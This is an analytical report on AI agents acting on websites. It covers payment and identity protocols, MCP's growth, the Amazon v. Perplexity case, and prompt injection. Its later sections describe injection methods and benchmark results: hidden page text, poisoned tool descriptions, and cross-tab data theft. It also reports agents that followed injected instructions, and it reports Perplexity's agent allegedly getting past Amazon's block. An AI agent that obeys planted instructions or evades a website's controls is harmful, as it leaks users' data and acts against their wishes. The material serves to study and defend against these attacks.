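Some companies propose to charge agents directly. HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, has included the code "402 Payment Required" since 1997, but few websites used it. A newer protocol, x402, uses the code to request payment. When an agent requests an article, the website can reply with the code and a price. The agent pays and repeats the request, and the website sends the article. Cloudflare and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, set up a foundation to promote x402.

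Cloudflare also began testing a way for websites to charge AI companies' crawlers in July 2025. Two months later, a group of internet companies introduced Really Simple Licensing, a standard for stating a website's terms and prices in a file that software can read. These projects mainly concern crawlers that copy pages for AI training and search, but they could also help publishers with agents, because a website that can identify and charge a crawler has much of what it needs to charge an agent.

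Setting the price is harder than collecting it. The largest publishers already sell access to AI companies for fixed fees, but Agrawal says most websites can't get such deals and the fees don't grow with AI use. He proposes paying each source according to how much it improved an agent's work. To calculate that, he would use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. It averages a source's contribution over every order in which the sources could be added.

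Suppose an answer is worth 4p with only source A, 2p with only source B and 10p with both. A adds 4p if it comes first and 8p if it comes second, when it raises the value from 2p to 10p, so it receives the average, 6p. B adds 2p if it comes first and 6p if it comes second, so it receives 4p. The two payments add up to the full 10p.

The exact calculation requires a value for every possible combination of sources, and ten sources have 1,024 combinations. Agrawal says calculating a one-dollar payment exactly could cost several dollars, so Parallel trains models to estimate it. He expects the payments to become meaningful for a wide range of websites within one or two years. But publishers would have to trust Parallel's estimates, and the method pays little for facts that many sites repeat. If ten websites carry the same football score and any one of them would be enough, each receives a tenth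 of the score's value, including the one that sent a reporter to the match.

### MCP's rapid growth

MCP is the best counterexample to the view that protocols spread slowly. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* that on MCP's second anniversary in November 2026, developers were downloading its software kits more than 700 million times a month, up from about 90 million a year earlier. Claude's users could choose from more than 10,000 connectors. ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). The foundation did not give the January number, so the increase could have started from a small base.

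MCP grew partly because programmers could adopt it without waiting for anyone else. A programmer who wants an agent to read a database can build the server and use it the same day. Stein found that software development accounted for 67 per cent of public MCP tools and 90 per cent of server downloads. His download figures leave out most ready-made connectors in chatbots, so they overstate programmers' share somewhat. On Smithery, a service that also records the use of remote servers, software development's share was about 80 per cent.

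Many companies also had an API to build on. Chidambaram and colleagues cite an analysis of 116 official MCP servers, which found that 89 per cent relied at least partly on an existing API. Even so, the typical server offered only 19 per cent of the API's operations.

Some of MCP's growth is growth in browsing. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or a whole computer, made up 14 per cent of the tools in Stein's collection but 45 per cent of downloads. Microsoft's Playwright server, for example, lets an agent open and operate web pages through MCP. An agent using it to book Priya's table would send it MCP messages while clicking through the restaurant's ordinary website.

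AI is also making protocols cheaper to adopt. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62 per cent of new MCP servers in February 2026, up from 6 per cent in January 2025. Cloudflare's scanner gives site owners a prompt for each missing feature, so that a coding agent can add it. This should help a hotel that wants more bookings but can't afford a programmer, though it won't persuade a newspaper that expects to lose money on every agent's visit.

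MCP's growth is therefore a good guide to what will happen with accounting software, project trackers and other services that already have an API and customers who want agents to use it. It is a much weaker guide to what will happen with small websites, whose owners may never have heard of MCP. Those owners may not need to know about it, since many of them rent their booking forms and checkouts from larger companies. If the company that provides the booking form for Priya's restaurant built an MCP server, it could offer the same tools for every other restaurant it serves, without asking each owner to write any code.

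## Permission to act and a website's right to refuse

A restaurant that gets an MCP server through its booking company has agreed, at least indirectly, to let agents book its tables. If Priya's agent browses the restaurant's website instead, the restaurant has made no such agreement and may never learn that an agent visited.

When an agent acts on a website, it matters which agent it is, whether the user authorized the action, and whether the website accepts agents. Suppose Priya is logged in to a shop that has saved her card details, and she asks her browser's agent to find a printer cartridge. The shop receives requests from her computer, with her internet address and the cookie that marks her as logged in. If the browser identifies itself as ordinary Chrome, the shop can't tell that an agent sent the requests, let alone which one. The cookie is the same whether she approved an order for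 £24.99 or only wanted to compare prices. The shop's terms may forbid agents, but an agent can reach the checkout without anyone reading them.

| Question | What the shop learns from an agent in Priya's browser | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | The name of a browser, which may be misleading | Web Bot Auth, a signature on each request |
| Did the user authorize this action? | Somebody has logged in to her account | AP2, a signed record of the purchase |
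| Does the website accept agents? | Nothing, since this is the shop's own decision | The shop's terms, its technical barriers and the courts |

An MCP server leaves less in doubt, but a dishonest program can still give it a false name. And connecting an agent to a shop does not mean the user has approved everything the agent might buy there.

### Identifying the agent

Since 1994, website owners have used robots.txt, a plain text file, to tell automated visitors which parts of a site to avoid. The file lists programs by name. Two lines ask one of OpenAI's programs to stay away from the whole site:

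```
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /
```

Amazon has used the file against many AI companies. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) reported six additions to the file in August 2025. By November, Amazon had also added ChatGPT-User, which fetches live information when someone asks ChatGPT a question (Modern Retail, 2025).

eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that these rules are not legally binding and that a bot can ignore them. The designers of robots.txt also had crawlers in mind. Google's documentation for site owners classes its agents separately, as "user-triggered fetchers", which generally ignore robots.txt because a person asked for the visit. An agent in an ordinary browser may never request the file.

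Programs also name themselves in the user-agent string, a line of text that accompanies each request for a page. Any program can copy another's string. Web Bot Auth, which a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force took up in 2025, makes the name much harder to fake. It works in four steps:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
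2. When the agent requests a page, its software signs part of the request with the private key. It attaches the signature, the time it was made, an expiry time and the address where the public key can be found.
3. The website fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks that the signature matches the request and has not expired.
4. If the check succeeds, the website knows which company's key signed the request. It can then admit the agent, limit what it does or turn it away.

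The signature covers the name of the website the agent is visiting, so a dishonest shop can't reuse a signed request to impersonate the agent at a bank. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests this way in 2025. Most small websites would leave signature checks to Cloudflare or another company that already filters their traffic.

Google's documentation uses the name Google-Agent for agents that run on Google's computers and act at a user's request. These agents give that name in their user-agent string, and Google publishes the internet addresses they use so that websites can detect impostors. Google is also experimenting with Web Bot Auth under the identity `agent.bot.goog`. Auto browse in Chrome appears to fall outside the documentation's description of Google-Agent, because it clicks from the user's own device. A shop that blocked Google-Agent could still receive orders from Chrome's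 agent, and they would look much like orders the customer placed herself.

Signing is also harder for an agent on the user's device. If Google put its private key in every copy of Chrome, somebody would soon extract it, so each copy would have to get its signatures from Google's servers or use its own key. A signature shows only who runs the agent, and even a well-known company's agent can order the wrong cartridge.

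### Proving that the user approved

When Priya buys something herself, the shop treats her click on "Pay now" as her consent. If an agent clicks the button for her and she later disputes the charge, the shop and her bank have little evidence of what she wanted. Google announced AP2 with a large group of payment companies and shops in September 2025 to supply that evidence.

AP2's specification calls its signed records mandates. If someone changes the price in a mandate after Priya signs it, the signature no longer matches. In version 0.2, from 2026, a purchase involves two mandates, because the shop and the payment company need to check different things. The checkout mandate records the items, the seller and the total, and the shop checks it against its own offer. The payment mandate records the amount, the payee and the payment method. The company that holds Priya's card details, perhaps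 her bank or a digital wallet, checks it before letting the payment proceed. The payment mandate also contains a code calculated from the checkout, which ties the payment to that order.

If Priya is present, the shop first commits to a final price. Her phone or computer then shows her the purchase on a screen the agent's model doesn't control. She approves it herself, for example with a fingerprint, because the model can propose a purchase but can't sign for her.

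If she is absent, there is no final price for her to approve yet. She instead signs "open" mandates in advance, which state her limits and identify the key that her agent will use. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it uses that key to sign "closed" mandates for the particular purchase. The shop and the payment company then have to check Priya's signature, the agent's signature and whether the purchase is within her limits. (The first version of AP2 used the name Intent Mandate for the record of her limits and Cart Mandate for the record of a particular basket.)

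Suppose Priya is about to board a long flight. She authorizes her agent to buy one cartridge of a specified model, from either of two shops, for no more than £30 including delivery. On Tuesday the cartridge costs £27.99 and delivery costs £3.50, for a total of £31.49. The agent overlooks the delivery charge and tries to buy it. Her wallet company finds that both signatures are genuine but refuses the payment because the total is over the limit. If the agent changed the limit to £35, Priya's signature would fail the check. The agent can ask her to approve £31.49 directly when she lands, or wait. On Wednesday the cartridge's price falls to £24.99, which brings the total to £28.49, and the payment goes through.

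The checks can enforce only the limits that Priya set. If she had left out the model number, a £28 cartridge that didn't fit her printer would have passed. A deceptive web page could also lead the agent to make a bad purchase within her limits. Card companies' rules and consumer law still determine who bears the loss, though the mandates provide better evidence for that decision.

A browsing agent that uses the card saved in Priya's account creates none of these records. The £31.49 order would go through unless the agent noticed the total or its developer had made it ask her before paying. UCP's checkout can include AP2's mandates, so in this respect a purchase through a protocol can be safer for the shopper and the shop. But a shop may still not want Priya's agent on its website, even if it is certain that she approved the purchase.

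### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon took that position against Perplexity, an AI search company that makes the Comet browser. Comet works like any other browser except for an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses that Amazon's servers exchange messages only with the user's browser, never with Perplexity's servers.

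Amazon's complaint describes months of warnings to Perplexity. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon told Perplexity that agents had to act openly in its store and that Comet was not allowed there. On 19 August 2025, Amazon set up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Amazon alleges that Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours that got past it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September, sent a formal demand to stop at the end of October and sued on 4 November.

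Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome and putting customers' data at risk. It also alleged that the agent didn't let customers shop for the best prices and misused Prime benefits, as Payments Dive reported. Amazon's conditions of use require agents to identify themselves, according to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. Perplexity could have complied by giving Comet's agent its own user-agent string, but it declined. Ropes & Gray note that this would have let Amazon block the agent.

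Perplexity answered that an agent has the same permissions as its user, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* reported in November 2025 that Perplexity accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition. In court, Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card number at a checkout. Amazon replied that filling in a form is much more passive than shopping, and that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper.

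Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an American anti-hacking law from 1986. The law forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, and it allows both criminal prosecutions and private lawsuits. Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which involved a service that used Facebook accounts with their owners' permission. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the appeals court decided that a platform can revoke a third party's access even when users have willingly shared their passwords, and that continuing after a formal demand to stop breaks the law. Amazon had sent Perplexity such a demand.

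On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to stop using the agent in Amazon's store while the case continued (Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026)). The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold the following week (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

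Three judges heard the appeal in June. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which it then uses to enter Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a news agency report carried by Stockopedia.

On 4 August the judges cancelled Chesney's order. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and they took that word to mean a person or an organization. They therefore considered the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it was. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not count as entering Amazon's computers, so it was the shopper who had accessed them. Rijo, in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), reports that Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

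The judges also had to explain why *Power Ventures* did not settle the matter. According to Ropes & Gray, the court in that case focused on whether the company was authorized and assumed, without much analysis, that it had accessed Facebook's computers. The judges also worried that, because the CFAA is a criminal law, Amazon's reading could make criminals of shoppers who used an AI browser. American courts generally interpret unclear criminal laws in favour of the accused.

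The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and that Perplexity might be liable under other laws. They added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. McCarthy, in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), welcomes the decision but warns that Perplexity may still face other legal problems.

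In August Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners had the right to guard against agents that behave dangerously and were best placed to do so (MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026)). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon filed a revised complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law rather than hacking law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). That accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, because the August ruling depends on how that communication was described. Chesney has set the trial for 27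 September 2027, according to Miller's *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date* (2026). No court order currently bars Comet from Amazon's store.

Amazon has some reason for hope about its contract claims. hiQ, a company that copied public profiles from LinkedIn, defeated LinkedIn's argument under the CFAA, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. However, hiQ had itself agreed to LinkedIn's terms, whereas Amazon's notice to unauthorized agents refers to conditions that its *customers* have accepted. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users instead. Amazon would presumably be reluctant to sue its own customers.

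### Amazon blocks Muse

Amazon has also kept using technical barriers. On 20 September it blocked Muse, a new assistant from Meta. Bishop reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026) that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from the assistant. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use stored passwords and payment details without seeing them.

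Muse runs on Meta's computers, while Comet's agent acts through a browser on the shopper's computer. Muse's visits are probably easier to recognize because they don't come from the shopper's usual device. Meta may also be in a weaker legal position than Perplexity. Ropes & Gray advises that an agent that contacts a website directly from its developer's servers could get a different result under the CFAA. If so, Google's cloud agents might need a website's permission while auto browse in Chrome would not, even if both used the same Gemini model to buy the same cartridge.

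Google has a direct interest in whether websites have the right to refuse AI agents. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

### The user's instrument or a separate visitor

Perplexity's supporters see an agent as the user's instrument. People already use password managers, translation tools and screen readers on websites without asking each site's permission. A customer who can't use a mouse might be unable to shop online without an agent. Supporters would say that if Priya may buy a cartridge from her account, the shop has no more right to choose the software that clicks the button than to choose her keyboard. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in court alongside Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The judges found EFF's *Brief of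 Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) the clearest document on how Comet works. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed Amazon's broad reading of the law.

A right to refuse agents would also let a large shop protect itself from competition. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, and TechSpot reports that Amazon made $68 billion last year, about a tenth of its total revenue, from advertising that agents would ignore. The appeals court gave this concern some weight, writing that the ban on Comet "would impair consumer choice".

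Amazon sees an agent as a separate visitor and compares it to a food delivery company, which takes orders for a restaurant only if the restaurant has agreed. Unlike a keyboard, the agent sends pictures of Priya's account to another company and takes instructions from that company's servers. Perplexity decides how its agent behaves, has its own commercial interests and can change the software overnight. If the agent places a thousand mistaken orders, the shop has to handle the returns. A shop that can't tell agents from people will also find it harder to spot a thief using stolen passwords. The News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, sided with Amazon in the appeal.

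Judge Tung's image of a key can support either view. A tenant can usually lend a house key to a friend without consulting the landlord, but an employee who lends an office pass to a stranger will probably be in trouble. An Amazon account is like the house because it holds Priya's own orders and address, but it is also like the office because it is part of a system Amazon runs for everybody.

The view that an agent is the user's instrument is more persuasive when the user chooses the task, runs the agent on her own device and approves anything important. It becomes weaker as the agent does more without her. An assistant that runs in the cloud all night, checks prices every minute and buys whatever it predicts she needs is much more like a delivery company. Pichai is particularly enthusiastic about agents that work around the clock, and a website has the best case for requiring those agents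 to get its consent.

A compromise would require agents to identify themselves but forbid websites from blocking them without a good reason, such as fraud or excessive traffic. Agents could identify themselves by signing their requests with Web Bot Auth. Currently, though, websites can easily block an agent that identifies itself but may let it in if it poses as Chrome. Companies will have little reason to sign their agents' requests unless websites treat signed agents better than unsigned ones, for example by letting them skip CAPTCHAs.

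### What each view means for browsing

If courts and lawmakers accept that agents are their users' instruments, agents will be allowed to click through almost any page that a person can, including those of shops that object. Pichai's prediction that agents will continue to browse would then face mainly technical obstacles, though these can still be serious. Amazon can keep improving its barriers and its rivals can keep evading them, as Perplexity allegedly did within a day, but shoppers won't want to rely on an agent that works only intermittently.

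If agents are separate visitors, their access depends largely on how websites give consent. Search engines have long treated the absence of a rule in robots.txt as permission. Under the same approach, agents could continue to browse most of the web, because most site owners, such as restaurants that take bookings, would not object. Agents would lose access mainly to large shops and other sites with a reason to refuse. If agents needed explicit consent instead, browsing would lose much of its advantage in reach over protocols, and an owner who had to approve agents anyway might as well offer them tools at the same time.

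Pichai's prediction would be true under either view, since it specifies no minimum amount of browsing. But if 10,000 restaurants allow browsing and Amazon does not, Priya's agent can book dinner almost anywhere and still be unable to order from the shop where she buys most things. Amazon might eventually admit agents on agreed terms, as airlines do with online travel agencies. It could then require those agents to use a protocol it chooses, which would give it far more control over what they see than its web pages do.

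## Hidden instructions in pages and tools

A website that allows Priya's agent may still contain text from people who want to misuse the agent. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into material an agent will read, such as a product review, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. The attacker doesn't need Priya's password, because the agent already has whatever access she gave it.

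### Why agents follow the wrong text

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, and each page or tool result as one sequence of tokens. The client marks where each part begins, and developers train models to give the user's words priority over a web page's. But the marks are part of the same sequence, and a trained model is likely but not certain to respect them. Databases once had a similar weakness, when attackers typed commands into forms that asked for a name. Programmers fixed it by sending their own command separately from the typed text, so that the database never ran the text as a command. Language models have no separate channel for untrusted text.

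An agent also cannot ignore everything that looks like an instruction. If a booking form requires dates to be written with the day before the month, the agent should follow that instruction.

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a fake council page about bin collections that Saxton published in September with six instructions for AI assistants. He put one in a visible note and hid the others, for example in white text on a white background and in an image's description. Software that extracts a page's text dropped two of the six and passed the other four to the model as ordinary text. The model received the price shown to human readers, £52 a year, and further down a request to tell Saxton that the service was free.

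How the client describes a page affects which instructions reach the agent. A screenshot of Saxton's page would show only the visible note. Screenshots exclude much hidden text, but an attacker can still write instructions in plain view and hope that nobody is watching the agent work. An accessibility tree would omit text that the page hides from screen readers, but it would include the image's description, which Saxton's extractor dropped.

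### Injection through web pages

Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) point out in *WASP* that a criminal who controls a shop's checkout page can already collect card numbers from everyone who uses it, so he gains little by hijacking an agent there. An attacker who can only add content to an honest company's page is more worrying. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, names user reviews and frames from other companies as possible routes, and Google's tests also cover advertisements.

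Attackers can also hide instructions in email, since anyone can send it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of a message with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal correspondence to the attacker. If a user asks an agent to summarize the inbox, the agent may follow those instructions. The attacker can send the same message to a thousand people and see whose agents comply.

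Criminals have begun to hide instructions for AI agents in web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

An agent in the user's own browser could do particular damage because the user is logged in to accounts there. Browsers normally stop a script on one website from reading data on another, so a malicious advertisement can't read the user's email in the next tab. An agent that can read both tabs could carry the data across. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* describes a successful theft of this kind from ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's former browser. It reports that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also met the preconditions for the attack, though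 an injection would still have to get past the model first.

### Injection through tools

An agent that uses a protocol reads less text, but some of it may still come from strangers. If the restaurant's server had a tool that returned customer reviews, an instruction in a review would reach the model just as it would on the web page. Reco, a security company, planted a false note in a sales record and asked an agent running on Anthropic's Fable model to write a follow-up message. The developer had instructed the model to treat such records as passive data, but the agent followed the note and looked up an unrelated company's deals.

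Attackers can also hide instructions in a tool's description, a route with no close equivalent in browsing. They can add a false rule about how the agent should use *other* tools, and the model will read it before calling any of them. The agent may then misuse an honest company's email tool without ever calling the attacker's tool, so the attacker's server would not appear in a record of the agent's calls.

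WebMCP makes this more of a concern because the agent receives tool descriptions from any page it opens, whereas Priya would usually have chosen which MCP servers to connect. *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* (Montti, 2026) reported that Chrome's guidance for developers includes a warning about manipulation through tools.

| | Browsing | Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent reads | Whole pages, with their reviews, advertisements and frames | Tool descriptions and replies |
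| Who can plant an instruction | The page's owner and anyone who can post or advertise there | The tool's author and anyone whose text the tool returns |
| What a hijacked agent can do | Most of what the user could do in the browser | Whatever the connected tools allow |
| Which accounts it can reach | Any that are open, unless the browser limits the agent | Those the user has connected |

A narrow protocol is safer if its author is honest. The restaurant's `find_tables` tool could return only times and table codes, which would leave a stranger nowhere to write instructions. An agent connected only to that restaurant could, at worst, make or cancel a booking. But people connect agents to many services at once. If Priya's agent also has access to her email and calendar, a false rule in one tool's description could affect all of them.

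### WASP and MCPTox

Evtimov and colleagues built WASP to measure how often web agents follow injected instructions that an ordinary website user could post. They gave agents easy tasks, such as commenting on a post, in working copies of GitLab and Reddit. The attacker could write a post, an issue or a comment but could not alter the rest of the page. They tested each of 21 attacker goals, including deleting a project and taking over an account, with two user tasks and two styles of injection, for a total of 84 tests.

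The agents began to follow the attacker in 17 to 86 per cent of the tests, depending on the model and the client, but achieved the attacker's goal in at most 17 per cent. In one successful attack, an agent that was supposed to upvote a post went to the account settings and replaced the user's email address. More often the agent got lost, clicked something irrelevant or went back to the user's task. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence." OpenAI's o1, one of the more capable models they tested, both began and completed the attacks most often, although OpenAI had trained it to rank its user's instructions above text from tools.

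When the attacker didn't know what the user had asked for and used a generic injection, the share of tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet began to comply fell from 50 to 32 per cent.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested poisoned tool descriptions. The researchers took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers, added a malicious tool to the list each model received, and then made an ordinary request, such as creating a file. An attack counted as successful if the model called a legitimate tool in the harmful way the malicious description specified. Across 1,348 cases and 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5 per cent of the time on average, with a high of 72.8 per cent for OpenAI's o1-mini.

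The most effective attacks changed one input of a call that the user wanted anyway, such as the recipient of an email, and succeeded 46.7 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but in less than 3 per cent of cases. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the description. Better reasoning made some models more vulnerable. Attacks on Qwen3-8b, a small model, succeeded 14.0 per cent of the time with its reasoning mode off and 41.8 per cent with it on.

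The two sets of results suggest a drawback to the short tasks that make protocols efficient. A hijacked browsing agent has to get through several pages to take over an account and may make a mistake on the way, while a single tool call can complete a theft. But the tests differ in their models, attacks and definitions of success, so they don't show that protocols are more dangerous than browsing.

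Neither test used attacks adapted to a defence. Evtimov and colleagues wrote their attacks by hand, while Wang and colleagues had language models draft them from examples and then checked the results. Both tests also used models that are now old. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* tested six somewhat newer models on tasks such as managing email. Injections misled them in 25 per cent of tasks on average, ranging from 13 per cent for GPT-5 to 43 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

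### Results from 2026

Anthropic publishes detailed figures for its own models in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The table combines figures from these cards, as VentureBeat and The Decoder reported them.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a screen, first attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
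| Claude Opus 4.6, February | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | The same, within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

The same model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but gave way to most of them when it operated a screen. This fits the view that agents are safer with a narrow set of tools, although the result may not apply to a shop's MCP server. The success rate for a single attempt can also make an agent look much safer than it is, because an attacker who can post a hundred reviews gets a hundred chances.

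By July the results for browsing were far better, with no attacks succeeding in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent. But the sample isn't random, because attackers look for whatever the tests missed.

Gray Swan, a security company, based its benchmark on public competitions in which people devised attacks against leading models. Competitors could adapt to the models they faced, but an attack that worked in a competition isn't necessarily the best one against a later model. Anthropic has tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that tries and combines techniques known to work. That attacker succeeded about 1 per cent of the time against an earlier version, a rate that PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk. Such a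 program adapts somewhat, but a skilled person who studies one defence for weeks can do more. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar tricks, tailoring the attack to each. Their attacks succeeded over 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, though the success rates originally reported for the majority were near zero.

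The trend has continued since July. Anthropic reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 was its most robust model so far on Gray Swan's benchmark, and released its successor, Fable 5.2, in November. Prompt injection has become much harder against the best models within a year, but a cheaper or older model may be nearly as vulnerable as those in WASP. Priya can't easily find out which kind of model her agent uses.

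### Google's defences in Chrome

Google assumes some injections will get past the model, so it has added checks around the model. Parker describes the design, which Google published in December 2025, shortly before it launched auto browse.

The main model reads the page and proposes an action. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action, so text on the page can't reach it directly. If it rejects the action, the main model makes a new plan, and after repeated failures Chrome can hand control back to the user.

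Chrome also limits which websites the agent may use during a task. In the full design, the agent may read some sites and may click and type on a smaller set. A separate check, which likewise never sees page content, must approve each addition. The model doesn't receive advertisements from sites the agent isn't allowed to read. Google began with a simpler version that has a single list of sites where the agent may both read and act.

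Another program checks each page for injections while the main model works, and can block actions they cause. Google also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious weaknesses.

Suppose Priya's agent is comparing printer cartridges and reads a review containing an instruction to open her email and forward her bank statements. The critic should reject the step because it has nothing to do with cartridges, and her email isn't on the list of permitted sites. But if the review contains only a false statement that a £28 cartridge fits her printer, the agent may add that cartridge to the basket. Both checks would probably allow this because it serves her stated goal and takes place on a permitted site.

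These checks take time and cost money because the critic has to run for every action. They can also block legitimate work, for example when a shop sends customers to another company's site to pay. Parker expects the system to need tuning to reduce unnecessary friction, but gives no figures for the attacks it stops or the legitimate tasks it blocks.

Evtimov and colleagues did measure how a much simpler defence affected task completion. They added a warning to the developer's instructions not to obey text on web pages. With GPT-4o reading the accessibility tree, the agent began to follow the attacker in 17 per cent of tests with the warning and 32 per cent without it. It completed 87 per cent of its users' tasks with the warning and 82 per cent without it. The other models also completed slightly more tasks with the warning, presumably because the attacks distracted them less. But all of those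 pages contained an attack, so the figures don't show whether the warning makes agents worse on ordinary pages. The warning also did little to protect Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which began to follow the attacker in 50 per cent of tests with it and 54 per cent without it.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich (2025), partly inspired Chrome's critic, but it separates the user's request from untrusted text much more strictly. It works in four steps:

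1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. It never sees the data those calls return.
2. A second model reads the untrusted data and extracts the values the program needs, such as a date. It can't call any tools.
3. The software that runs the program labels each value with its origin.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks those labels against fixed rules, and stops or asks the user if a rule forbids the call.

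Suppose Priya asks her agent to find the restaurant's confirmation email and send the booking time to her friend Tom. The plan is to search her email, extract the time and send it to Tom's address from her contacts. A hidden instruction in the email to forward her bank statements might affect the second model's output, but that output can only be a value for the time. It can't add a step to the plan or change the recipient. At worst, Tom receives a wrong or strange time.

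The labels can stop leaks that ordinary restrictions allow. *Operationalizing CaMeL (2025)* points out that if an agent may send email at all, an injection can use a plausible message to leak private data. With the labels, CaMeL can allow a message to Tom that contains the booking time and forbid one that contains a bank statement. The paper also criticizes CaMeL for writing its plans in a restricted form of Python, because the language's flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where data will go.

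Debenedetti and colleagues report in the revised version of their paper that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. Users would therefore lose about one in twelve of the tasks the agent could otherwise do. *Can CaMeLs Talk? (2026)* calls the loss comparatively modest and reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure on AgentDojo than several less demanding defences.

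That loss would probably be larger in a browser. The planning model can write a program in advance because each tool's inputs and outputs are known beforehand. On an unfamiliar website, the agent has to look at each page before it can decide where to click, which CaMeL doesn't allow the planning model to do. This strong defence is therefore more practical with protocols than with browsing. But the planning model still has to read the tools' descriptions, so CaMeL offers little protection against dishonest tool authors like those in MCPTox, and somebody has to vet the tools first.

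### Asking the user

When automatic checks fail, Priya is the remaining safeguard. Chrome's agent asks her before it visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. It should also stop before it makes a purchase or payment or sends a message, but Parker writes only that it "will try to pause", because a model makes some of the decisions about when to pause.

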